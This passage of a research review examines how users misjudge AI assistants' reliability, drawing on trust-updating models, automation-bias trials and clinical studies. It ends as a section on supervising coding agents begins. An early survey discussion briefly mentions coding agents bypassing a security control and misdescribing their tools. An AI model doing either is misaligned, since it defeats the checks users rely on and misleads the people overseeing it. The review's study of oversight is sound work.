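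The coverage figure is less striking than it looks, because participants had to describe only one occasion. Even if all 23 types had been equally common and each of the 36 participants had picked one at random, they would have covered only about 18 types on average. The types people mentioned most were not the ones most people had experienced, which is better evidence that memory is a poor guide to frequency. The correlation between how often a type was mentioned and how many people had experienced it was −0.06, although 36 accounts spread over 23 types give only a rough measure. Participants may also have chosen their most striking story over their most typical one, but a manager who asks for an opinion of an assistant may well get the same kind of answer.

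An overseer who reads online complaints would face a similar problem. The number of Reddit posts about each type of failure was also unrelated to the share of participants who had experienced it (correlation 0.03).

Participants rated the more severe types of failure as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61. They gave an average severity of 4.2 out of 5 to agents bypassing a security control and 1.8 to agents misdescribing the tools they had. These ratings are opinions, and nobody tested how often users caught each type of failure. If the ratings are right, users won't remember some of the worst failures because they never noticed them.

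People who had experienced a type of failure considered it less serious than people who had not, and were more willing to keep delegating. One participant threw away an agent's changes and personally redid the work, but still called the failure only slightly serious. Mittal and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people gave more weight to a risk they had read about than to one they had experienced. Their recruitment could also have contributed, because they chose people who used agents often, and anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure would not have taken part.

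The survey shows that users fail to think of many failures they have experienced, but it did not test their recall of successes, which they may forget just as often. If they forget both at the same rate, successes will still make up about the right share of what they remember. To test for a bias toward successes, researchers could ask users to recall both and compare their answers with a log of the agent's work.

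### Misremembering whose idea it was

A user can also remember an outcome but forget whether she or the assistant was responsible for it. Psychologists call memory of where something came from "source memory". *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 184 people who worked partly with a chatbot.

Participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They produced half of the ideas and half of the sentences alone, and took the rest from the chatbot. Few of them later guessed that the study was about memory.

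About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with the AI's help. They answered the same question about the wording. They received no feedback on their answers. The table gives the results for the ideas.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea's source identified correctly | Average confidence (out of 100) |
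|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 80 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 79 |

Participants claimed 62% of the AI's ideas as their own when they had written a sentence about them. Random guessing would have been more accurate, since it would have been right half the time. Their confidence was a poor indicator of these errors. Putting the idea into their own words may have made it feel like theirs. They remembered the source of the wording better, with 79% to 92% accuracy.

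This kind of confusion can lead users to misassign both credit and blame. If a user takes a good suggestion from an assistant and later remembers it as her own, she undercounts the assistant's successes. If the suggestion was bad, she undercounts the assistant's errors and thinks less of her own ability. Zindulka and colleagues point out that she may also trust a document too much because she has forgotten that an AI wrote part of it.

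These mistakes can make an assistant seem more or less reliable than it was. Suppose an assistant and a user each contribute 100 ideas, and 60% of the assistant's ideas and 90% of the user's are good. The user writes up all of the assistant's ideas, and the assistant writes up all of hers. If she confuses their sources as often as participants did in the two mixed conditions, and equally often for good and bad ideas, she will remember both herself and the assistant as having been right about 75% of the time. That is 15 percentage points too high for the assistant and 15 too low for her. If the assistant had been better than the user, she would remember it as less reliable than it was.

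The experiment did not test whether success or failure affects who gets the credit. Its ideas had no right answers, and participants, unlike many real users, could not look back at their chats. They also said they remembered working on about 27% of the sentences they had never seen. Some participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues may likewise have "recognised" failures that never happened to them, so its results should be treated with caution.

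### Felt and measured speed

Few studies have compared people's overall impressions of an AI tool with measurements of the same work. The best-known example concerns speed, not reliability. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

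Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had reduced the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The measured times came from the developers themselves, who reported how long they had spent on each task, and the totals contradicted their overall impression. This is a good argument for keeping a log, but it does not prove that the developers misremembered. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so each had to estimate how long a task would otherwise have taken. Their final estimate was also close to their original prediction, which suggests that they may have relied partly on what they had expected.

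A tool's speed is also weak evidence of how often it is right. An assistant could give correct answers that take a long time to request and check, or save time while making mistakes that nobody finds until later. The trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about a tool's overall benefit even after using it on many tasks, but it can't show that they overestimated its accuracy.

Its result is also out of date as a description of AI tools. In February, METR (2026) published early results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits an estimated 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough to allow for a slowdown of up to 9%.

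METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI might have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

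In May 2026, METR reported a survey of 349 technical workers, who gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Looking back to March 2025, during the first trial, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement.

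METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The survey did not measure how fast anyone worked, so it cannot show whether the gap found in early 2025 has narrowed as the tools have improved.

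## How an estimate of reliability changes after each success and error

A person's opinion of an assistant months after using it depends on both what she learned and what she has since forgotten. Psychologists can largely remove the effect of forgetting by revealing the correct answer after every case and immediately asking for a new estimate. These experiments provide the strongest evidence against a general bias toward successes. People who see every outcome often rate good automation below its true reliability, and one error can lower their opinion more than several successes raise it.

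### Estimates made after every case

The most detailed evidence comes from three experiments by Hutchinson and others, which Strickland and colleagues (2024) later analysed together. The 240 participants were students at the University of Western Australia. They classified each ship on a simulated display as one of six types and rated their confidence in that choice. An automated aid then recommended a type, which the student accepted or rejected. After the screen showed the correct type, the student used a slider to estimate the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the aid would classify the next ship correctly.

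In the first experiment, the aid was right on 90% of the first 40 ships for one group and 60% for the other. It was right on 75% of the remaining 80 ships for both groups. Nobody told the students about the change.

Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues reported the other two experiments, which used larger changes and 160 ships, in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022). In one, the aid's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, or stayed at 75% for comparison. In the other, it started at 90%, fell to 30%, 50% or 70% for 40 ships, then returned to 90%.

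The students' estimates moved toward the aid's true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The most recent case had a large effect, so estimates dropped sharply after an error and were higher after a success.

Students didn't start by believing the aid was nearly perfect. Strickland and colleagues inferred their starting estimates of its accuracy by fitting a mathematical model to their answers. The average estimate was 78% in the group whose aid was initially right 90% of the time, and 74% in the group whose aid was initially right 95% of the time. In the third experiment, the researchers told students beforehand that the aid had been right 90% of the time, and the average starting estimates were still only 77% to 84%.

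However, the group whose aid began at 55% overestimated it, with an average starting opinion of 67%. Students seem to have begun with a moderately good opinion of the aid, which was too low for an excellent aid and too high for a poor one. The slider may have added to the underestimates, because it returned to 50% before each judgment and could have pulled high answers down.

Poorly calibrated estimates can still help people compare systems if the estimates differ when the systems' reliability differs. This *sensitivity* is close to what Lee and See call resolution. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both sensitivity and calibration, varying how much people use a decision aid and how noticeable its errors are.

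People's trust can quickly come to reflect a system's accuracy. In *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues asked 30 people to inspect drinking glasses in a simulated factory. Their only clue was a warning light, and they saw the true condition of each glass after deciding whether to examine it. They used seven warning systems, with accuracies from 30% to 90%, for 30 glasses each. After one glass, their trust did not reliably differ between the systems. After five, the systems' order by average trust matched their order by accuracy.

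### Two rules for updating an estimate

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes users as combining their prior expectations of a system with the behaviour they observe. Learning models specify ways they might do this.

The simplest model assumes that the aid has one fixed reliability. A person's starting opinion is worth a certain number of imaginary successes, u, and imaginary errors, v. She then adds the real cases:

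estimate = (u + successes) / (u + v + cases)

In beta-binomial updating, an overseer's estimate of reliability is u/(u + v), where each success adds 1 to u and each error adds 1 to v. If she starts with u = 7 and v = 3, her estimate is 70%. After 36 successes and 4 errors, it is 43/50, or 86%. The order of the cases makes no difference, and each new case changes the estimate less as the record grows. One more error would lower her estimate by less than two points, but if she had seen 1,000 cases and her estimate was 90%, an error would lower it by less than a tenth of a point.

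Under this model, some apparent underestimates are reasonable, because a short record without errors doesn't prove that an adviser is perfect. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports a loan-decision experiment in which people whose adviser had made no errors rated it only 86% reliable on average. A person who started with u = 1 and v = 1, so that every level of reliability seemed equally likely, would reach the same figure after five successes and no errors.

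The delta rule does not assume that reliability is fixed. If R is the current estimate, and x is 1 after a success and 0 after an error, then

new estimate = R + α(x − R)

As in the Rescorla–Wagner model, the change is a learning rate, α, multiplied by the difference between what happened and what the person expected.

Suppose her estimate is 90% and α is 0.1. An error lowers the estimate to 0.9 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9), or 81%. The next success raises it to 82.9%, and each further success adds a little less. After six successes it is 89.9%, and the seventh brings it back above 90%.

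The error lowered the estimate by nine points, whereas a success at 90% would have raised it by only one. The rule is not biased against errors. Someone who expects a success nine times in ten is much more surprised by an error than by a success, so an error changes her estimate more. If the aid really is right nine times in ten, the frequent small gains and occasional large losses balance on average.

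A higher learning rate lets people notice changes sooner, but it also makes their estimates less stable. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the estimate, a measure of its typical distance from the truth, for an aid that stays 90% reliable for a long time.

| Learning rate | Cases needed to close at least half the gap after a change | Typical error if reliability stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|
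| 0.03 | 23 | 4 points |
| 0.10 | 7 | 7 points |
| 0.35 | 2 | 14 points |

The best learning rate depends on how often the assistant changes. Users need a high rate if it changes often, but would do better with a rate that shrinks over time if it never changes. Beta-binomial updating is a delta rule with a shrinking rate, equal to 1 divided by the number of real and imaginary cases so far, including the new one.

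The first ship experiment shows how the two rules differ. Suppose both groups had started at 70%, with u = 7 and v = 3 for the beta-binomial rule and α = 0.03 for the delta rule. The table gives the average estimates each rule would produce, not the students' answers.

| Ships seen | Beta-binomial, 90% group | Beta-binomial, 60% group | Delta rule, 90% group | Delta rule, 60% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
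| 40 (just before the change) | 86% | 62% | 84% | 63% |
| 60 | 83% | 66% | 80% | 68% |
| 120 | 79% | 70% | 76% | 74% |

After 80 ships at the same 75% reliability, the beta-binomial rule still leaves a nine-point gap between the groups, because it weights the first 40 ships as heavily as the last 40. The delta rule gradually discounts the first 40. Both rules lag behind a change in reliability, so lagging does not by itself show careless thinking.

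### Learning at two speeds

Strickland and colleagues compared eight models, including both of these rules. The best overall was a "two-kernel" delta rule, in which a person updates two estimates after every case, one slowly and one quickly. She normally reports the slow estimate. If the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed, she reports the fast one.

For the group that began with the 90% aid, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was 31 points. The table applies these values to someone whose two estimates both start at 90%.

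| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Estimate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| After an error | 87% | 59% | 29 | 87% |
| After a second error | 85% | 38% | 47 | 38% |
| After a success | 85% | 60% | 25 | 85% |

One error hardly changes her answer, but two in a row cut it to 38%, and a single success then restores most of the loss. Averages like these may not describe any particular student, and the model also allows for random variation in people's answers. Still, the example shows how someone can react strongly to recent events without forgetting a long record.

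The ordinary delta rule had trouble explaining both patterns at once. It underpredicted the effect of the latest case when the learning rate was low, and didn't match the slower changes over many ships when the rate was high. The two-speed version fitted best in seven of the eight groups. In the other group, one student with unusual answers accounted for much of the difference, and the two-speed version fitted best once the researchers left that student out.

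The beta-binomial model did poorly because it gives old and recent cases equal weight. Equal weighting would be dangerous for monitoring a system that can suddenly fail. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack on a decision aid with a long record of success. An operator who weighted every past case equally would be very slow to notice the damage, much slower than one who favoured recent cases.

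Reacting to the latest case helped the students follow the larger changes, but it was less useful for predicting the next ship. The students raised their estimates after a success, even though another success was then slightly less likely because the researchers had fixed the number of successes in each small block.

Students also differed widely in which model fitted them best. The best model was clear for 83% of the students. Among these students, one of the two delta rules fitted best for 26% to 61%, depending on the group. In one group, 37% were best fitted by a model in which people keep the same estimate until they have strong evidence against it, then change it suddenly. In the group where the aid's reliability fell only from 90% to 70%, 47% were best fitted by a model with no learning. Some of those students may not have been trying to follow the aid's reliability.

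The task may have encouraged students to change their estimates often. Strickland and colleagues note that in earlier work that favoured sudden jumps in estimates, the slider started at the person's previous answer, which made it easier to leave the estimate alone. The students in their own study had to move it from 50% every time. Most users of an assistant never have to put a number on its reliability, and may be less inclined to revise their opinion after each answer.

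### Whether errors count for more than successes

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured changes in trust rather than in estimated reliability. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw an automated aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. The computer told them whether the final answer was right, which also revealed whether the recommendation had been. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

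| Recommendation | Person's first answer | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

Yang and colleagues found that wrong recommendations lowered trust two to four times as much as right ones raised it. Earlier studies had found the same asymmetry with only one or two failures among many successes. In Yang and colleagues' study, it persisted when as many as 12 of 40 recommendations were wrong.

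People gained more trust in the aid when it corrected their mistake than when it confirmed an answer they already had right. An engineer may likewise gain more trust in an assistant when it finds a bug she overlooked than when it points out one she had already seen. A wrong recommendation reduced trust less when the person rejected it and got the right answer anyway. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the recommendation is equally wrong whether or not the person catches it. It suggests that users may be too lenient toward an assistant whose mistakes they have caught so far.

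An ordinary delta rule can make errors change trust more than successes do, a pattern often described as a negativity bias. Averaged over the three figures for each kind of recommendation, trust rose by about 1.6 points after a right one and fell by about 4.3 after a wrong one. If trust behaved like an estimate of reliability, a single learning rate of about 0.06 would produce these changes at a trust rating of 73, close to participants' average of about 71 at the end of the experiment. Participants could therefore have been reacting to surprise without giving errors extra weight.

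The match is not conclusive, because trust is an attitude rather than a probability. The delta rule also predicts that errors should lower trust more in the 90% group, where expectations were higher. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on how much trust changed, although 75 people split into three groups might be too few to detect one.

Long-run estimates are a better test of bias. If people used twice the learning rate for errors as for successes, they would keep underestimating the aid however long they used it. Their estimated odds of success (successes for each error) would settle at half the true odds, so they would judge a 90% reliable aid to be about 82% reliable. The persistent underestimates in the ship experiments are consistent with this bias, but slow learning and the position of the slider could also explain them.

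The same averages from Yang and colleagues imply that trust will hold steady if the aid is right about 73% of the time, since the gains and losses then cancel out. Yu and colleagues found a similar turning point in the glass factory, where trust rose over time for systems that were more than 70% accurate and fell for less accurate ones. This turning point may just reflect people's starting estimates. A person who starts with an estimate near 70% will raise it for a better system and lower it for a worse one, and the starting opinions in the ship experiments were mostly near 70% or a little above it.

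Trust can also recover quickly. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, people bet on a robot before and after watching a video of it at work. Failure alone reduced the average bet by 2.5 or 3.4 units, depending on the type of failure, and success alone raised it by 1.3. When the video showed a failure followed by a success, the average bet was no lower than before the video. But a short video cannot show how people would react to failures over months of use.

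### When early errors have lasting effects

Hutchinson and colleagues found that students who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates later, even when the aid was performing well again. Slow learning alone would produce some of this effect. With a learning rate of 0.03, about 30% of the original gap between estimated and actual reliability remains after 40 cases, and 9% after 80.

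In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues showed participants a brief flash of blue and orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, and asked which colour was more common. An automated aid recommended an answer on each of 300 trials. The researchers warned participants that the aid's accuracy might vary but never told them whether their own answers or the aid's were right.

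The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for another 45. Trust fell in both groups. Participants with the declining aid kept their trust in it at first and then lost some, while those with the improving aid trusted it less and less, even as it became perfect.

In a second experiment, with 49 new participants, the aid started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth of six blocks and stayed there. This time, trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that an aid should be about 70% reliable before people start using it, since trust may not recover from a worse start.

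Low early trust may not have caused the problem. During the first block, participants trusted the 70% aid less than the earlier group had trusted the 50% aid. The lack of feedback is another possible cause. When a perfect aid disagrees with someone, that person is always wrong, but she may blame the aid if she isn't shown the correct answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 70% group received no feedback either and still came to trust its aid more.

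The group whose aid improved from 50% became more accurate as the aid got better, so they were probably following its advice on at least some trials, even as they reported less and less trust in it. A manager who asked only for their opinions of the aid would have missed how much it was helping them.

In the glass-factory experiment, by contrast, participants' trust came to match each system's accuracy, even though they used seven systems in random order and often moved from a bad one to a good one. They knew when they were starting with a new system, and they saw every outcome. Announcing an update might similarly encourage users to reconsider an assistant that used to perform badly, though none of these experiments tested announcements on their own.

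### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model forecast and make errors were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform the human.

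A loss of confidence after errors shows an aversion to algorithms only if people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than a person's. The loan-decision experiment is a useful test of this because participants received recommendations from a human, an AI or a conventional decision-support system. Those who saw their adviser fail rated its reliability at 83%, compared with 86% for those who saw no failure, and departed further from its recommendations. Neither measure differed significantly between human and machine advisers.

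In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, people reported more trust in the human adviser (an average rating of 85) than in the decision-support system (78) or the AI (76). The paper presents this as evidence against the theory that people expect machines to be almost perfect and then react badly when they fail. People trusted the machines less from the start, and a failure lowered an adviser's perceived reliability by less than four points.

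In experiments on persuasive advisers by Jones and colleagues, a poor record reduced the AI's influence far more than a human's when people had full feedback, as algorithm aversion would predict. But the AI with the poor record was no less persuasive than a human with the same record, so people weren't avoiding it.

Algorithm aversion seems to depend on the task and on what people can choose instead. People who compare a forecasting model with their own judgment may abandon it after seeing it make an error, but they may still prefer a fallible machine to guessing when they have no idea of the answer.

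### Underestimating an aid and still relying on it too much

People can underestimate an aid's reliability and still follow its errors. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students accepted more of an aid's recommendations when they thought it was more reliable than themselves. Suppose that an aid is right 90% of the time, but a user thinks it is right 80% of the time and that she would be right 60% of the time without it. If she always follows whichever she thinks is more reliable, the aid or her own judgment, she will accept every recommendation, including the wrong ones.

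That policy may even be her best option if she can't tell which recommendations are wrong. It becomes a problem if she could have caught some of the errors by checking. Estimates and behaviour can also diverge over time, and Hutchinson and colleagues found that they diverged more after people had experienced low reliability.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* shows how harmful accepting a system's advice can be. Participants decided whether faces matched, first alone and then with advice from a simulated facial recognition system. When the system was wrong, most participants failed to overrule it, and their accuracy fell between the first and second answers. It fell by 31% of its initial level when they had the most time, and by about 45% when they had less. These figures are imprecise because the system made only two errors at each level of time pressure,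 but they show that people gave up correct answers because of bad advice.

The other explanation is that people in the experiments by Hutchinson, Yang, Yu and their colleagues could learn whether every recommendation was right, which ordinary users can't. If a user applies the delta rule only to the outcomes she learns, her estimate will settle near the success rate among those outcomes. For the earlier user who noticed a smaller share of errors than of successes, that rate was 91%, although her assistant was right only 80% of the time.

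A real negativity bias would partly correct this. If her learning rate were twice as high for the errors she noticed as for successes, her estimate would settle at about 83%, close to the true 80%. If she learned every outcome, the same bias would lower her estimate to about 67%. A bias that makes people underestimate automation in the laboratory could therefore make them more accurate at work, where many errors go unnoticed.

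## How misjudged reliability leads to automation bias

A user may believe her assistant is right 91% of the time when the true figure is 80%. This does harm only if it changes how she works. In the usual account, the overestimate leads her to check the assistant less, so she accepts errors she would otherwise have caught and overlooks problems the assistant missed. But an overestimate doesn't always reduce checking, and people also accept errors from assistants they don't overrate.

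### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than it needs. Researchers had typically treated it separately from automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Complacency may depend as much on how busy people are as on what they believe about the system.

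Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong output, and an omission error when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. Lee and See describe an omission error by the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

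In studies of warnings, too much compliance with alerts causes commission errors, and too much reliance on silence causes omission errors.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments to see how an aid's quality affects people's responses to its alarms and silences. People followed more alarms without checking when a larger share of alarms were right (a regression coefficient of 0.74), and likewise accepted more silences when a larger share of those were right (0.89). Checking fell as the aid improved, apparently more steeply for silences (−0.90) than for alarms (−0.52), although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

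Checking a better aid less often is sensible, but people may mistakenly use their experience of an assistant's alerts to judge how reliable it is when it raises none. An engineer who is impressed by Assistant One's hits and stops reading unflagged changes will let all 16 of its misses through.

People can judge the reliability of an aid's alarms and silences separately if they get enough feedback. In one of Schuler's experiments, 125 participants looked for threats in images with an automated aid while also doing a manual tracking task. They received feedback after every trial and adjusted their responses to alarms and to silences according to how often each had been right. Engineers seldom get this kind of feedback about silences.

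### The checking loop

Checking also supplies the evidence for the next estimate of reliability. Let k be the share of cases that the user checks and p the assistant's true reliability. Suppose that she picks cases at random, that checking catches every error, and that she counts every unchecked case as a success. Then

apparent reliability = 1 − k(1 − p)

This is the earlier formula for counting unknown answers as successes, except that her own checking now determines the share of errors she notices. For an assistant that is right 80% of the time, 100 cases give these results:

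| Cases checked | Errors found | Errors accepted | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 2 | 18 | 98% |

If a user checks less when the assistant appears more reliable, she finds fewer errors, which makes it appear more reliable still. Suppose she handles 100 cases a month and the assistant gets 20 of them wrong each month. She checks every case in the first month, and afterwards checks a share equal to 2.5 times the previous month's apparent error rate, which is the number of errors she found divided by all 100 cases. She finds 20 errors in the first month, so she checks half of the cases in the second and finds 10. She then checks a quarter and finds about five, and in the fourth month she checks an eighth and finds two or three. She now thinks the assistant is 97% or 98% reliable, and she accepts 17 or 18 of its 20 errors.

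The result depends on the multiple of 2.5, which is only an illustration. A more cautious user who checked at five times the apparent error rate would keep checking everything.

The loop also depends on a mistake in her arithmetic. In the second month, she found 10 errors in the 50 cases she checked. Dividing the errors by the cases checked would have given her the correct error rate of 20%, because cases picked at random are a fair sample.

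The damage is smaller when some errors surface on their own. Suppose a quarter of the errors she doesn't catch surface later, perhaps through a customer's complaint, and she counts them too. With the same multiple of 2.5, she will end up checking 20% of cases and believing that the assistant is 92% reliable. Of every 20 errors, she will catch four, another four will surface later, and 12 will stay hidden.

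With a review tool, the loop is probably stronger when the tool flags nothing than when it flags a problem, because an engineer who acts on a flag often finds out whether it was right.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

Checking takes time, and some errors do little damage. Let q be the probability that a case is wrong, h the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from accepting it, and c the cost of checking. On average, a check is worthwhile if

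q × h × L > c

The engineer with a 1,200-line unflagged change can use this to decide how to spend her twenty minutes. Suppose reading a defective change would reveal the defect half the time. With Assistant Two, 5% of unflagged changes are defective, so reading is worthwhile only if a missed defect would create more than 800 minutes of work, or about 13 hours. With Assistant One, 80% are defective, and the threshold is 50 minutes.

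If she would lose only an hour to a defect, then, she should approve the change unread when using Assistant Two. She will sometimes let a defect through, but that doesn't make her decision wrong or biased. Researchers who count only accepted errors can mistake a sensible policy for automation bias.

By the same condition, a misjudgment matters only when it changes her decision to check. If a defect would waste 200 minutes, she should read the change whenever the chance of a defect is above 20%. If she thinks the chance is 1% when it is really 5%, she is still right to skip the check. But if she thinks it is 5% when it is really 30%, she will skip a check she should have made.

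People seem to weigh such trade-offs. Schuler's participants accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats so they could focus more on the tracking task, and over time they moved closer to the strategy Schuler had calculated to be best. Schuler cautions that this strategy needs more testing.

### Other reasons people accept errors

People sometimes accept advice they don't much trust. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and others, in which 223 dermatologists relied little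 on AI overall and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

Time pressure has a similar effect. In the face-matching experiment, wrong advice reduced people's accuracy more when they had less time, even though they had just as little reason to think the system reliable.

Low self-confidence also matters, since people compare an assistant with themselves. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, notes that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced,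 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience brings skill as well as confidence, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Persuasive wording can make a single answer convincing regardless of the assistant's record. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, far more people adopted the AI's answer after a conversation than after a one-line hint. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, but notes that the clinical studies it covers did not test this directly.

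Citations can also make an answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The physicians were never shown the correct answers during the procedure. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

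| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases. But it was reasonable to pay attention to the sources. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The physicians ended up with 141 right answers in the 219 decisions, but would have had 171 if they had always switched to CORA's answer. Judged by accuracy alone, they relied on CORA too little. A clinician might still have good reason to resist the AI's answers if its errors were more dangerous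 than her own.

The study also cannot establish that the sources caused the switching. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the sources, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it, even though they were told to judge the sources separately.

Shared responsibility can lead a team to check too little even when everyone knows how reliable the tool is. Suppose the engineer expects a colleague to catch half of the defects she misses. Her reading then prevents only half as much loss, and under Assistant Two the threshold rises from 800 minutes to 1,600. If the colleague assumes the same about her, they may both approve the change unread. Reading also takes twenty minutes of the engineer's own time, while most of the harm from a defect may fall on a customer. This reasoning is based on the cost condition, not on an experiment.

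### Randomised trials with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, that tested how wrong advice affects doctors trained to use AI. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to error-free recommendations and the other half to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

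| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence intervals were 8 to 20 points for the loss in the reasoning score and 10 to 27 points for the loss in correct diagnoses. Both losses are averaged over all six cases. If the errors reduced correct diagnoses only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 37 points.

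The trial shows that the quality of the advice mattered a great deal, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias than its title suggests. In three cases, one group received wrong advice while the other received correct advice. Because no group worked without AI, the trial cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. It also did not vary what physicians believed about ChatGPT's reliability.

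AI errors did much less harm in another trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 2.3%. Accuracy improved with AI assistance more often than it fell. It fell in 32 observations, 12 of which met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error.

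Those 12 cases are 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the 120 in which the model was wrong. The 10% figure is the better guide to automation bias, since the 0.2% is low mainly because the model was seldom wrong. Even 10% may be too low, because pathologists might have misdiagnosed some of the 120 without any help, and in those cases the model could not have turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

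The two trials used different measures and very different error rates, so they don't show that pathologists resist bad advice better than other physicians. The balance of gains and losses matters most to a hospital deciding whether to use an assistant. But a low number of harmful cases does not mean that staff would notice if the assistant became less reliable.

### How people supervise coding agents

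A coding agent can run commands and change files as well as write code, so its user has to decide which actions to allow. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can approve each action or let the agent approve its actions automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data that Anthropic published in early 2026:

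| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
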